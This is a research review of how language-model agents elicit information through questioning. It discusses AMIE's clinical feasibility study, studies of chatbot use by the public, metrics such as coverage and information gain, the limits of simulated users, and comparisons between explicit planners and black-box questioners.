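Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, followed individual patients and checked their diagnoses eight weeks later. Google's AMIE system interviewed them by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Schaekermann (2026), who co-led the research, announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

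AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5. During the interview, it keeps a written summary of the patient's story, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and it uses these to write the next question. The list of diagnoses resembles a belief state, but AMIE has no stated rule for scoring possible questions, so its planning is still black-box. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the patient's account and asks the patient to correct it. The patient's doctor then receives the transcript and a summary.

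Of 114 patients who started the interview, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended their appointment. Technical problems or departures from the study's procedure ended 12 interviews. The other two ended because the patient wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for the visit, and that topic fell outside the study. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, as well as anyone without a laptop or desktop computer.

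A physician watched every interview live and could stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress, potentially harmful advice or a request from the patient to end it. No physician did. On three occasions, the physician spoke to the patient:

- to rule out an emergency by clarifying symptoms;
- to explain when to seek emergency care;
- to correct AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future.

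Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six interviews. The difference may come from a revised count in the published version.

Three other physicians rated each transcript. On every criterion, they rated most interviews favourably or very favourably. They gave unfavourable ratings for family history in four cases, past medical history in two and medication history in one. These numbers are small, given that AMIE had no access to medical records. However, the physicians did not compare AMIE's questions with another way of questioning the same patient.

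AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice was correct in 55. Doctors received the list before the visit, so the final diagnosis wasn't fully independent of AMIE. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgment that the list may have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases, though they may also have been simpler.

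Brodeur and colleagues also extracted the probabilities in AMIE's written reasoning after each turn. AMIE's uncertainty fell by similar amounts whether or not it reached the right diagnosis, and neither confidence nor entropy predicted accuracy. After the first turn, its list of diagnoses was already much better in successful interviews than in unsuccessful ones, and further questions improved the list only in the successful ones. An explicit planner that relied on such probabilities could become certain of the wrong diagnosis while appearing to gain information. But AMIE didn't choose its questions to reduce entropy, so the study doesn't test such a planner.

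The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would have done as well with a questionnaire, a simpler chatbot or no interview at all. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

### What patients and doctors thought of the questions

In interviews with 20 of the patients, many praised AMIE's detailed questions, which they preferred to the usual checklist. They said AMIE used plain language and helped them organise their thoughts, without the pressure they often felt in a clinic.

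Patients' trust in AMIE was weaker. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Most of the others were neutral or gave no rating. Patients also rated its empathy and its handling of their concerns lower than the physicians did, and lower than actors playing patients had in earlier studies. One reason the actors were more comfortable may be that they had no medical secrets of their own to protect.

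Even these ratings may be too favourable. Patients knew a physician was watching, and they filled in the survey only after that physician had talked to them and corrected any errors. They also volunteered for the study and received $25 to $50.

Answering questions by text takes effort, especially for people with a lot to report. The supervising physicians said that older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly, took many medicines or had complicated histories. A limit on the number of questions would not account for this effort, because one question about current medicines may take longer to answer than five about a cough.

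Doctors returned 60 surveys about the visits. In 16 cases, they had not managed to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing 75% of the time, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, doctors said they could spend less of the visit gathering information and more checking what the patient had already told AMIE. The study didn't measure whether that led to better care.

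### Where good medical advice gets lost

AMIE leads the conversation, while people who consult a general chatbot usually decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the second situation in a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

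In the study, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the whole scenario and no person was involved. Participants who used the same models named one in their final answers at most 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that these participants had.

Bean and colleagues also measured what happened in between, which helps to show where the information got lost.

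| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The average drops by about 26 percentage points between the first and second stages. Missing information could explain much of this, but so could models misunderstanding what participants had told them. The figure drops by at least another 34 points between the second and third stages. Models had already named a relevant condition by then, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Better questions could help indirectly, by giving the model enough information to suggest fewer wrong conditions, but clearer answers would probably help more.

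The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with incomplete information. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, or 30% of the sample, the participant never did. The study gives no single figure for how much of the gap comes from these omissions. A sample of 30 is too small for a precise estimate, and an omitted symptom doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

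Participants left out some details deliberately and others because of how they used the chatbot. One participant seems to have held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which did little to prompt the model to explore other causes.

The other half of the task was choosing the right kind of care, and the models did this correctly only 56.3% of the time even when given the whole scenario. Participants using the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time.

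The participants could reread every symptom on the page, which real patients can't do. But patients can notice further symptoms when asked, and they have a stronger reason to get the answer right. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study compared models with one another and with ordinary sources, so it doesn't show how much it would have helped to have a model interview people systematically.

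### When GPT-4 asked the questions

An earlier experiment did vary how people conveyed what they wanted. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues gave each of 388 participants one of three tasks: getting recommendations for articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or setting rules for valid email addresses. These tasks have no single correct answer, so the system had to learn what each person thought.

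GPT-4 asked some participants to judge invented examples, some to answer yes/no questions and some to answer open-ended questions. Others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For article recommendations, two more groups rated existing articles, which the system chose at random for one group and to cover a range of subjects for the other.

Afterwards, GPT-4 predicted each participant's decisions on new cases. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues also tracked how quickly the score rose during the five-minute session. On this measure, a method that learned the important things early did better than one that reached the same score only at the end.

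Questioning beat the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons by the final score, and in 7 of 10 by the measure that included speed. Yes/no questions did better than the paragraph in all three tasks, although the advantage in the bread task could be due to chance. For articles, questioning also did significantly better than having people rate examples.

Participants rated mental effort on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. The questions didn't seem to change their opinions, because people whom GPT-4 had questioned gave much the same answers on the test cases as those who had written a paragraph.

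For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Seeing an actual address evidently helped the participant recognize a view they had not managed to write as a rule, much as examples helped the sweater shoppers.

The experiment shows that answering questions can be better for users than explaining everything themselves. It doesn't show that planning the questions helps, because GPT-4 produced all three kinds of question from a prompt, without a belief state. In preliminary tests with simulated users, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between choosing existing examples at random, by uncertainty or by variety. PEP likewise gained little from choosing its questions carefully.

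### The comparison nobody seems to have made

A trial of planning itself needs groups that differ only in how the agent chooses its questions. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an explicit planner with the same model given a plain prompt, with people randomly assigned to each. The test of CollabLLM with 201 people comes close, because it included a version that was prompted, but not trained, to ask questions. But CollabLLM has no belief state, and its training also changed how it wrote the document.

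A better trial would have three groups, all using the same language model and question budget. In the first, the model would write each question without a planner. In the second, a planner would keep a belief state and ask the highest-scoring question. The third would use the same belief state and candidate questions but pick among them at random. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the whole planner helps, and comparing the last two would show whether choosing questions by score helps.

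The second comparison would need far more people. With simulated users, Uncertainty of Thoughts beat direct prompting by an average of 14.5 percentage points. If a planner raised real people's success rate by a similar amount, from 55% to 70%, a trial with about 160 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If careful selection raised the rate only from 70% to 75%, the trial would need about 1,250 people per group, nearly as many as in Bean and colleagues' whole study.

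## What information gain, coverage and efficiency measure

A trial of planning would also need a way to decide which agent did better, and the usual measures often rank agents differently. Suppose three agents each help a user choose a laptop. The user has five hidden information units: a price limit, and whether they want a light machine, a dedicated graphics card, a touchscreen and Windows.

- Agent A recovers everything except the price limit in three turns, by asking about two of the units together.
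- Agent B asks about one unit at a time and recovers all five in five turns.
- Agent C asks one compound question, "How much can you spend, and do you need it to be light or have a dedicated graphics card?" It gets three answers and makes its recommendation.

### One set of dialogues, several winners

If the hidden list has *n* units and the agent recovers *r* of them in *T* questioning turns, then

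$$\text{coverage} = \frac{r}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{information acquisition rate} = \frac{r}{T}$$

Coverage F1, which VagueBench uses, scores the final answer instead of the questions. It combines precision, the share of the needs assumed in the answer that the user really has, and recall, the share of the user's needs that the answer meets.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If A's recommendation respects the four units it recovered and assumes nothing about price, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. If A wrongly assumes a limit of $1,000, precision and F1 both drop to 0.8. If that guess is right, A scores 1.0, the same as B, without asking about price.

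Information gain comes from the agent's belief state. The expected gain is a forecast for a question the agent might ask, whereas the gain over a finished conversation is the fall in entropy from the first belief state to the last:

$$G = H(b_0) - H(b_T)$$

Suppose the agents initially consider 16 price bands equally likely, and a yes and a no equally likely for each of the other four units. Learning the price limit then provides 4 bits of information, and learning each of the others provides 1 bit. The table also assumes that the agent has at most ten turns to ask questions and succeeds only if it recovers all five units.

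| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning turns | 3 | 5 | 1 | C |
| Coverage of the hidden list | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | B |
| Units per turn | 1.33 | 1.0 | 3.0 | C |
| Coverage F1, with no guesses | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.75 | B |
| Fall in entropy, in bits | 4 | 8 | 6 | B |
| Bits per turn | 1.33 | 1.6 | 6 | C |
| Success | no | yes | no | B |
| Length, counting a failure as ten turns | 10 | 5 | 10 | B |

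The rate rewards compound questions and stopping early. If C asked one more question and learned that the user wants a touchscreen, its coverage would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, but its rate would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. Coverage has the opposite fault of not penalizing extra turns, so an agent that needed fifty questions to recover all five units would tie with B.

Coverage also counts every unit equally, so A scores higher than C even though C gained more bits. Neither measure shows which units matter most to the user, and neither works for an oral history interview, where nobody has a list of what is worth knowing.

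Averages can hide these differences. Mean coverage across the three dialogues is 0.8, but only one has complete coverage. *When and What to Ask* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition of coverage: the share of answered conversations in which the agent resolved every item on its checklist before answering. The paper also reports how often an agent keeps asking after it has everything it needs. Averaging rates can also mislead. The mean of the three rates is 1.78 units per turn, but the agents recovered a total of 12 units in 9 turns, or 1.33 units per turn.

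The order of the questions can matter too, and coverage does not measure it. Huang and colleagues, whose tests withhold facts needed to solve maths, logic and medical problems, had models work through diagnostic pathways in which one finding determines the next question. Models that asked in the right order reached the correct conclusion more often, even among conversations where they had recovered every necessary fact.

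### Success and conversation length

An agent can succeed at its task without learning anything. Huang and colleagues report that on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details removed, a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60% to 70% correctly before asking any questions. They therefore also measure *final sufficiency*, which is whether the information the agent acquired allows only one answer, regardless of the answer it gives. Their test also reuses each opening problem with different hidden answers, so that always guessing the most likely answer fails.

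An agent can also fail despite having enough information. When Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished Twenty Questions dialogues, stronger models identified the item more often.

Conversation length depends on what the average includes. If an agent succeeds in a share *s* of conversations, and each failure counts as the full question budget *T*<sub>max</sub>, then

$$L_{\text{all}} = s\,L_{\text{success}} + (1 - s)\,T_{\text{max}}$$

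Hu and colleagues report the average number of turns for Uncertainty of Thoughts and its rivals, both over won games and over all games. With Llama 2 70B on the 111-item guessing game, one method won two games (1.8%), taking 11.0 turns on average in those games, while another won twelve (10.8%), taking 15.6. Over all games, the second method was slightly more efficient, averaging 19.5 turns compared with 19.8 for the first. Its longer average for wins may only mean that it also won some of the harder games.

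*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses success and the all-conversations average to test how well models discover hidden preferences. Its benchmark covers Twenty Questions, personalised answers and personalised summaries. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping questions. Averaging scores over topics would hide this gap.

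In this benchmark, the agent drafts an answer after every turn, and a judge ends the conversation as soon as a draft satisfies every preference. The conversation's length therefore measures how soon the agent produced a good enough answer, but not whether it would have stopped there without the judge.

### Becoming more certain of the wrong answer

Suppose an agent thinks four laptops are equally likely to suit the user best, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the user would be happiest with the fourth. The agent misreads a reply and ends up with 97% on the first laptop and 1% on each of the others. Its entropy is now 0.24 bits, so it has apparently gained 1.76 bits of information, even though the probability it assigns to the right laptop has fallen from 25% to 1%.

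A tester who knows the right answer, θ*, can measure the change in its probability instead:

$$G^* = \log_2 b_T(\theta^*) - \log_2 b_0(\theta^*)$$

Here *G\** is −4.6 bits. The two measures agree on average if the agent's probabilities are correct, because learning then moves belief towards the truth more than away from it. Their averages can differ if the agent is wrong about how people answer, or if the right answer isn't among its hypotheses. In the second case, entropy can fall to zero even though the agent has no chance of being right.

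*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves that, when a model reasons by itself, a fall in the entropy of its answer does not imply that the true answer has become more probable. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites two experimental examples. In one, a model could give its answer a higher probability when a user talked it into a wrong one. In the other, confirming one step of a longer problem could make confident mistakes more common until the model had the rest of the evidence. In the Boston clinic, AMIE's uncertainty likewise fell about as much when AMIE was wrong as when it was right.

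Agents that plan their questions explicitly can also gain information without becoming steadily more accurate. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes an agent that lists features of the user's situation, such as what triggers a headache, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. On all three test sets, the total fall in entropy grew as the agent asked more questions, but its accuracy on murder mysteries did not rise steadily.

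BALAR also shows why information gains measured in bits aren't comparable across agents. Its language model labels each possible reply as likely, neutral or unlikely, and a fixed rule turns the labels into numbers. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, "yes" is likely under the first and unlikely under the second, and the reverse holds for "no". If "likely" counts three times as much as "unlikely", the question yields 0.19 bits. If it counts nine times as much, the same question yields 0.53 bits. BALAR can also add a new feature during the conversation when its existing questions aren't informative enough. A feature with four equally likely values adds 2 bits of entropy, so the agent's progress appears to reverse when it adds something it had overlooked.

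Scoring every agent's questions against the same outside list of candidates is one way to make the numbers comparable. Huang and colleagues did this for Twenty Questions, and their score matched people's preference between two questions in 76.5% of 200 pairs. But models whose questions scored about the same differed substantially in how often they found the answer.

### Rates that leave out most conversations

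VagueBench's acquisition rate leaves out conversations in which the model asked nothing. As a result, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom asks, ties with the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B at 0.80 on fully vague requests. If each model had asked exactly one question in every conversation where it asked any, Gemini would have recovered about 3 units per 100 requests and Qwen about 68.

A rate based on so few conversations is also unstable. On requests with only the goal hidden, Gemini asked questions in six of 250 cases, and its rate was 0.00. A fairer comparison would report units recovered per request, counting zero whenever the agent answers without asking, alongside the number of questions.

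The share of requests on which an agent asks a question is just as misleading by itself, since an agent that always asks would score 100%. In *CLEAT*'s tests, some methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in how accurately they told vague instructions from complete ones.

### Scoring the answers instead of the questions

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, score a conversation from its transcript, without a hidden list or the agent's belief state. They reward an assistant for information that is relevant to the user's question and new to the conversation:

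1. A program splits each of the assistant's answers into sentences.
2. An embedding model turns the user's question and each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning.
3. Each sentence gets a weight, *w*, according to how closely its vector points in the same direction as the question's. Unrelated sentences get little or no weight.
4. The program adds the weighted sentences to a matrix, *J*, which records how much the conversation has covered in each direction of meaning.
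5. The score for the turn is half the logarithm of the growth in the matrix's determinant, a number that grows fastest when new sentences point in new directions.

In symbols, if *z<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for sentence *i* and σ² is a constant,

$$J_t = J_{t-1} + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma^2} z_i z_i^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{gain}_t = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\det J_t}{\det J_{t-1}}$$

Suppose there are only two directions, battery life and weight, and *J* starts with a 1 for each, so its determinant is 1. A sentence about battery life with *w*/σ² equal to 1 raises the battery life entry to 2. This doubles the determinant, a gain of 0.5 bits. Repeating the sentence raises the entry to 3 but gains only 0.29 bits. A sentence about the laptop's weight with the same *w*/σ² would instead have gained another 0.5 bits.

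He and colleagues tested whether people prefer the conversation with the higher score. On MT-Bench, a set of paired conversations with human votes, the measure matched the majority preference 84.0% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the best of six language models acting as judges. On Chatbot Arena, a more varied set, the measure matched 65.8% of the time and the best judge 66.4%. A score that adds up each answer's similarity to the conversation, with no discount for repetition, matched only 44.5% of clear majorities on MT-Bench, which is worse than guessing.

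Adding new and relevant material to answers raised the score by 5.7, compared with 0.11 for repetition and 0.03 for irrelevant padding, so the measure does not reward length alone.

The measure counts only what the assistant tells the user, which is its main limitation for elicitation. A question such as "How much can you spend?" adds almost nothing to the score, and the formula leaves out the user's reply. An assistant that wrongly guesses the user's needs and describes ten unsuitable laptops in detail could outscore one that asks. Researchers could apply the same mathematics to users' replies, but He and colleagues did not test that. The score also never goes down, so a false statement and its later correction can both raise it. He and colleagues say that factual accuracy needs a separate check.

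A hidden list can't include considerations the user has never thought of, such as the lug depth of a hiking boot. *PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces both a system that adds such considerations to its answers and a guide for scoring them. The guide covers how well an answer fills gaps in the user's knowledge, whether the agent takes an appropriate amount of initiative, and whether the answer still addresses the user's request. GPT-5 gives an overall score from 0 to 5. On medical questions, PROPER raised the average score for Llama 3.1 8B from 2.19 to 3.86.

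The second and third criteria are useful because an agent could otherwise raise its coverage by mentioning everything. But the score depends on GPT-5's estimate of what the user needed to know, which no user confirmed. PROPER also asks at most one question per answer, so its results provide little evidence about questioning.

### The simulated user as a measuring instrument

Most of these measures depend on what the simulated user will reveal. In VagueBench, it answers every part of a compound question. *InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) limits its simulated user to revealing at most one piece of information per message. Under that rule, agent C's question would recover one unit instead of three, and C's rate would drop from 3.0 to 1.0, the same as B's. Rates from tests with different rules are therefore not comparable.

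InfoQuest gives each of its 1,000 scenarios a checklist of five things the agent should find out, and allows ten turns. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed an average of 4.39 items in 7.99 turns. Part of that score may be due to help from the simulated user, which has access to the list of missing items and gives subtle hints after two unproductive turns. An agent that asks poor questions can therefore gain credit by waiting. It is hard to prevent a simulated user from leaking hidden information, because it needs that information to answer questions.

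Simulated users also tend to want the same thing throughout a conversation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shoppers' preferences may emerge or change, but VagueBench keeps them fixed so that others can reproduce the results. If a question made a real shopper realise that weight mattered more than screen size, a test with fixed preferences would count the better recommendation as a mistake.

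How much a user volunteers can matter more than the choice of agent. In Tsaknakis and colleagues' study, users normally only answer questions. When one experiment also let them comment on drafts, GPT-4o-mini's success rate at summarising patents rose from 64% to 100%. In the main tests, GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. This could favour GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, because models from the same family may share a style or assumptions, but the study doesn't measure whether it did. InfoQuest reduces this risk by using a separate model as the judge.

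In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people. They recruited 451 participants to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier by giving more detail at once and complaining less when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the participants'.

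Describing these differences to a simulator doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The participants were playing assigned roles, so the study probably understates how much simulators differ from customers with their own problems.

The study also casts doubt on automatic measures of success. The test marks a task as complete if the company's database ends up in the expected state. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. As a judge, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete, but its overall ratings of the conversations were higher by 18% of the scale.

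*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, which makes the simulated user more difficult by repeatedly rewriting the simulator's instructions and keeping the versions that cause the agent to fail most. The user might reveal information later or press the agent on unresolved points, but must keep the same goal. A conversation counts as valid only if language models judge that it includes everything the agent needs to know and that the user behaves naturally, consistently and without obstructing the task.

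Sharma and colleagues measure reliability as well as average success. If an agent completes a task in *c* of five valid conversations, the estimated probability that it would succeed four times out of four is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{5}{4}$$

An agent that succeeds in four of the five conversations gets a reliability score of only 0.2, because only one of the five possible sets of four conversations excludes the failure. On shopping tasks, StressSim reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's average success from 0.59 to 0.38 and its reliability score from 0.32 to 0.10. These figures measure how the agent performs with users chosen to be difficult for it, so they don't estimate its performance with typical customers.

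An agent trained with an unrealistic simulator may also learn the wrong habits. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects how well a trained assistant works with people, and describes ordinary chat models as poor substitutes for users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the range of behaviour in real and simulated users, since a simulator could match the average user and still leave out unusual ones.

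Zhou and colleagues still suggest using simulated users to compare many agents cheaply. People would then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and researchers would report whether the agents rank in the same order.

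## Explicit planning compared with black-box planning

How much an explicit planner's score means depends on what it was up against. Researchers compare explicit planners with at least four kinds of black-box agent, and some are much harder to beat than others:

- With direct prompting, the model gets the task and writes the next question.
- With a plan-first prompt, it also gets instructions to think ahead in words before it asks.
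- A reasoning model left to itself has learned to think at length before answering, but nothing tells it to think about what to ask. According to *Reasoning While Asking*, such models reason extensively even when critical information is missing.
- A trained questioner has learned from rewards or examples which questions work, and writes them without calculating a score.

A method that beats direct prompting shows only that some kind of planning helps. The other three comparisons test whether a belief state and a scoring rule are worth having.

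| Black-box rival | Explicit planner and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | UoT with GPT-4, five datasets | Planner ahead by 14.5 points on average |
| Direct prompting | BED-LLM, Twenty Questions | Planner ahead by 40.4 points on average |
| Direct prompting | CA-BED, murder mysteries and Twenty Questions | Planner ahead by 21.8 points on average |
| Plan-first prompt | UoT with GPT-4, five datasets | Planner ahead by 19.5 to 38.4 points |
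| Prompt to reason before each question | BED-LLM, Twenty Questions | Planner ahead by 18.6 to 41.8 points |
| Reasoning model | BED-LLM with a small Gemma 4, Twenty Questions | Planner modestly ahead |
| Trained questioner | BED-LLM with a small Gemma 4, Twenty Questions | Trained model ahead in most categories |
| Trained questioner | PEP, new users' preferences | Planner ahead by about 12 points |
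| Trained questioner | UoT, fully vague requests in VagueBench | Trained model ahead, with coverage of 0.67 against 0.49 |

Explicit planners beat both kinds of prompt by wide margins, but their results against reasoning models and trained questioners are mixed. The PersonaCUABench, YIELD and Learn-to-Ask studies did not test an explicit planner.

### What models can do without a planner

Huang and colleagues measured how well models ask questions unaided. Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in maths, logic, gene regulation, medicine and Twenty Questions. For all but Twenty Questions, the researchers know the smallest number of facts that is always enough to determine the answer. For example, an agent that has to tell a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle apart may need three facts: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

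In the logic problems, the model gets rules and some facts about a person called Alice, and has to work out whether she has a certain trait. When Huang and colleagues asked how many more facts were needed, models wrongly answered "none" for only 0.6% of the problems. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They were even worse at naming the missing facts. No model picked the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts to pick helped only a little.

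Models did much better when they could ask one question at a time. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of five models obtained enough information to settle the answer. In the gene problems, models had to predict which stable state a network of genes would reach.

| Model | Logic, 1 fact missing | Logic, 3 missing | Genes, 1 missing | Genes, 4 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 62.8 |
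| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 38.0 | 99.2 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 40.5 | 72.9 | 10.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 97.8 | 90.3 | 72.9 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 71.0 | 27.5 | 62.9 | 20.0 |

GPT-5 nearly always got the three facts it needed in the logic problems, but in 81.5% of those conversations it kept asking questions after it had enough information. In the gene problems, stopping too early was more common, and Gemini 3 Flash took only 1.2 turns on average when four facts were missing. No model was best at everything, so a good score on one kind of problem is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

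The instructions also told the models that they did not have enough facts. The scores therefore measure how well models ask questions after being told they need more information, whereas in VagueBench most models answered vague requests without asking anything.

In the logic and gene problems, models often got more of the information they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns instead of asking them all at once. An example from Huang and colleagues suggests why. A patient has pain somewhere in the arm. The agent learns that the pain is worst in the hand, and later asks whether a finger clicks when it bends, a sign of trigger finger. An agent that had to ask everything at once would have wasted questions on the elbow and wrist.

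Spreading questions out doesn't always help. In one set of maths problems, gpt-oss-120B asked an average of 2.4 questions when it needed four facts, and had enough information only 60% of the time. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) had models play games that depended on sharing private information, with a fixed amount of text divided over different numbers of turns. Longer exchanges were often no better than having one model summarise what it knew and the other act on it immediately. The model with the information chose what to say, so this wasn't a direct test of spreading out questions, but it suggests that a thorough first message can sometimes replace a conversation.

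A bad first question usually did little harm. Huang and colleagues compared logic conversations that began with a useful question with those in which only the second question was useful. For 12 of 14 models, the rates at which the two groups obtained enough information were within 5 percentage points of each other. This weakens the case for using a lot of computation to find the perfect opening question, at least when the agent has ten turns. A wasted question would do more harm if the agent had only three or four.

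### CUP, which searches through possible conversations

Before each turn, CUP, the planner for products and films described at the start, simulates 50 continuations and favours questions with a high expected information gain when deciding which branches to explore. Each simulated step earns a reward:

$$R = S - 0.1 + 0.2\,\text{EIG} - 0.5F$$

Here *S* is 1 if the user accepts a recommendation, and *F* is 1 if the user rejects it. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, which favors finishing early. CUP simulates the user's replies by looking up the remaining candidates' features in a table, without calling a language model.

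Ling and colleagues gave every method five turns to find the target among 300 candidates. The figures below are averages over their four test sets with Qwen3-4B. The other two models they tried gave similar results.

| Method | Success, % | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 37.3 | 4.1 |
| Reasoning in words before each reply | 43.0 | 4.0 |
| Planning several steps ahead in words | 46.5 | 4.7 |
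| UoT | 55.0 | 4.7 |
| BED-LLM | 59.4 | 4.4 |
| Chopra and Shah's planner | 64.2 | 4.2 |
| **CUP** | 84.9 | 4.0 |
| CUP, one step ahead only | 69.4 | – |
| CUP, search without information gain | 76.0 | – |
| CUP, random actions | 53.3 | – |

Look-ahead and information gain both matter, and look-ahead contributes slightly more. Choosing well matters far more for CUP than for PEP, which did almost as well with random questions. One reason may be that CUP has to find a single target in a few turns, so every poor question leaves many candidates. The random version of CUP may also make random questioning look worse than it is, because CUP's possible actions include making a recommendation, and choosing at random could end some conversations too soon.

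### GPS, which plans over a graph of conditions

Whether someone can get disability benefits may depend on their age, income and level of disability. *GPS* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules like these to decide what to ask. A language model reads the relevant documents and turns them into a graph. Each condition is a point on the graph, and the possible replies lead to other conditions and eventually to an answer. The agent removes the routes that each reply rules out and keeps asking until one answer remains.

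If several conditions could come next, GPS asks about the one with the shortest average route to an answer:

$$\ell(n) = \frac{1}{|P_n|} \sum_{p \in P_n} \text{len}(p)$$

*P<sub>n</sub>* is the set of routes from condition *n* to an answer, and len(*p*) is the number of unknown conditions on route *p*. Suppose age leads to an answer by two routes, one with one unknown condition and the other with three, so the average is 2. If the routes from disability level average 3, GPS asks about age first. GPS doesn't use probabilities, so it isn't a full explicit planner, but people can inspect its graph and its rule.

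Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the model that builds the graph. The model gets no reward if the graph leads to a wrong answer. If the answer is right, the reward is larger when the graph reaches it in fewer turns and when its branches separate the possible answers well.

A third-party summary of *GPS* (2026) gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell shows the success rate in percent, followed by a weighted count of questioning turns.

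| Method | Synthetic questions | ConditionalQA | ShARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.2 (7.9) | 70.3 (3.0) | 49.3 (5.1) |
| UoT | 32.8 (7.1) | 60.3 (4.3) | 70.5 (3.3) |
| BED-LLM | 40.9 (6.4) | 52.8 (5.3) | 62.2 (4.2) |
| Clarify-DPO, a trained questioner | 59.2 (4.7) | 72.0 (3.5) | 78.5 (2.9) |
| GPS without reinforcement learning | 52.2 (5.6) | 67.7 (3.6) | – |
| **GPS** | 60.2 (4.6) | 73.4 (2.9) | 79.3 (2.4) |

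GPS beats the trained questioner by only about one point, and it does worse without reinforcement learning. Training therefore contributes more to its success rate than the graph does, though the graph may help it finish sooner. The evidence for the graph is clearer on ShARC, where GPS matched Clarify-DPO even though Clarify-DPO had trained on that dataset.

UoT and BED-LLM both did worse than the untrained model on ConditionalQA. Only 24.5% of that dataset's questions lack information, so the two planners, which assume something is missing, probably asked many unnecessary questions, as UoT did in VagueBench.

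### Why the comparisons are uneven

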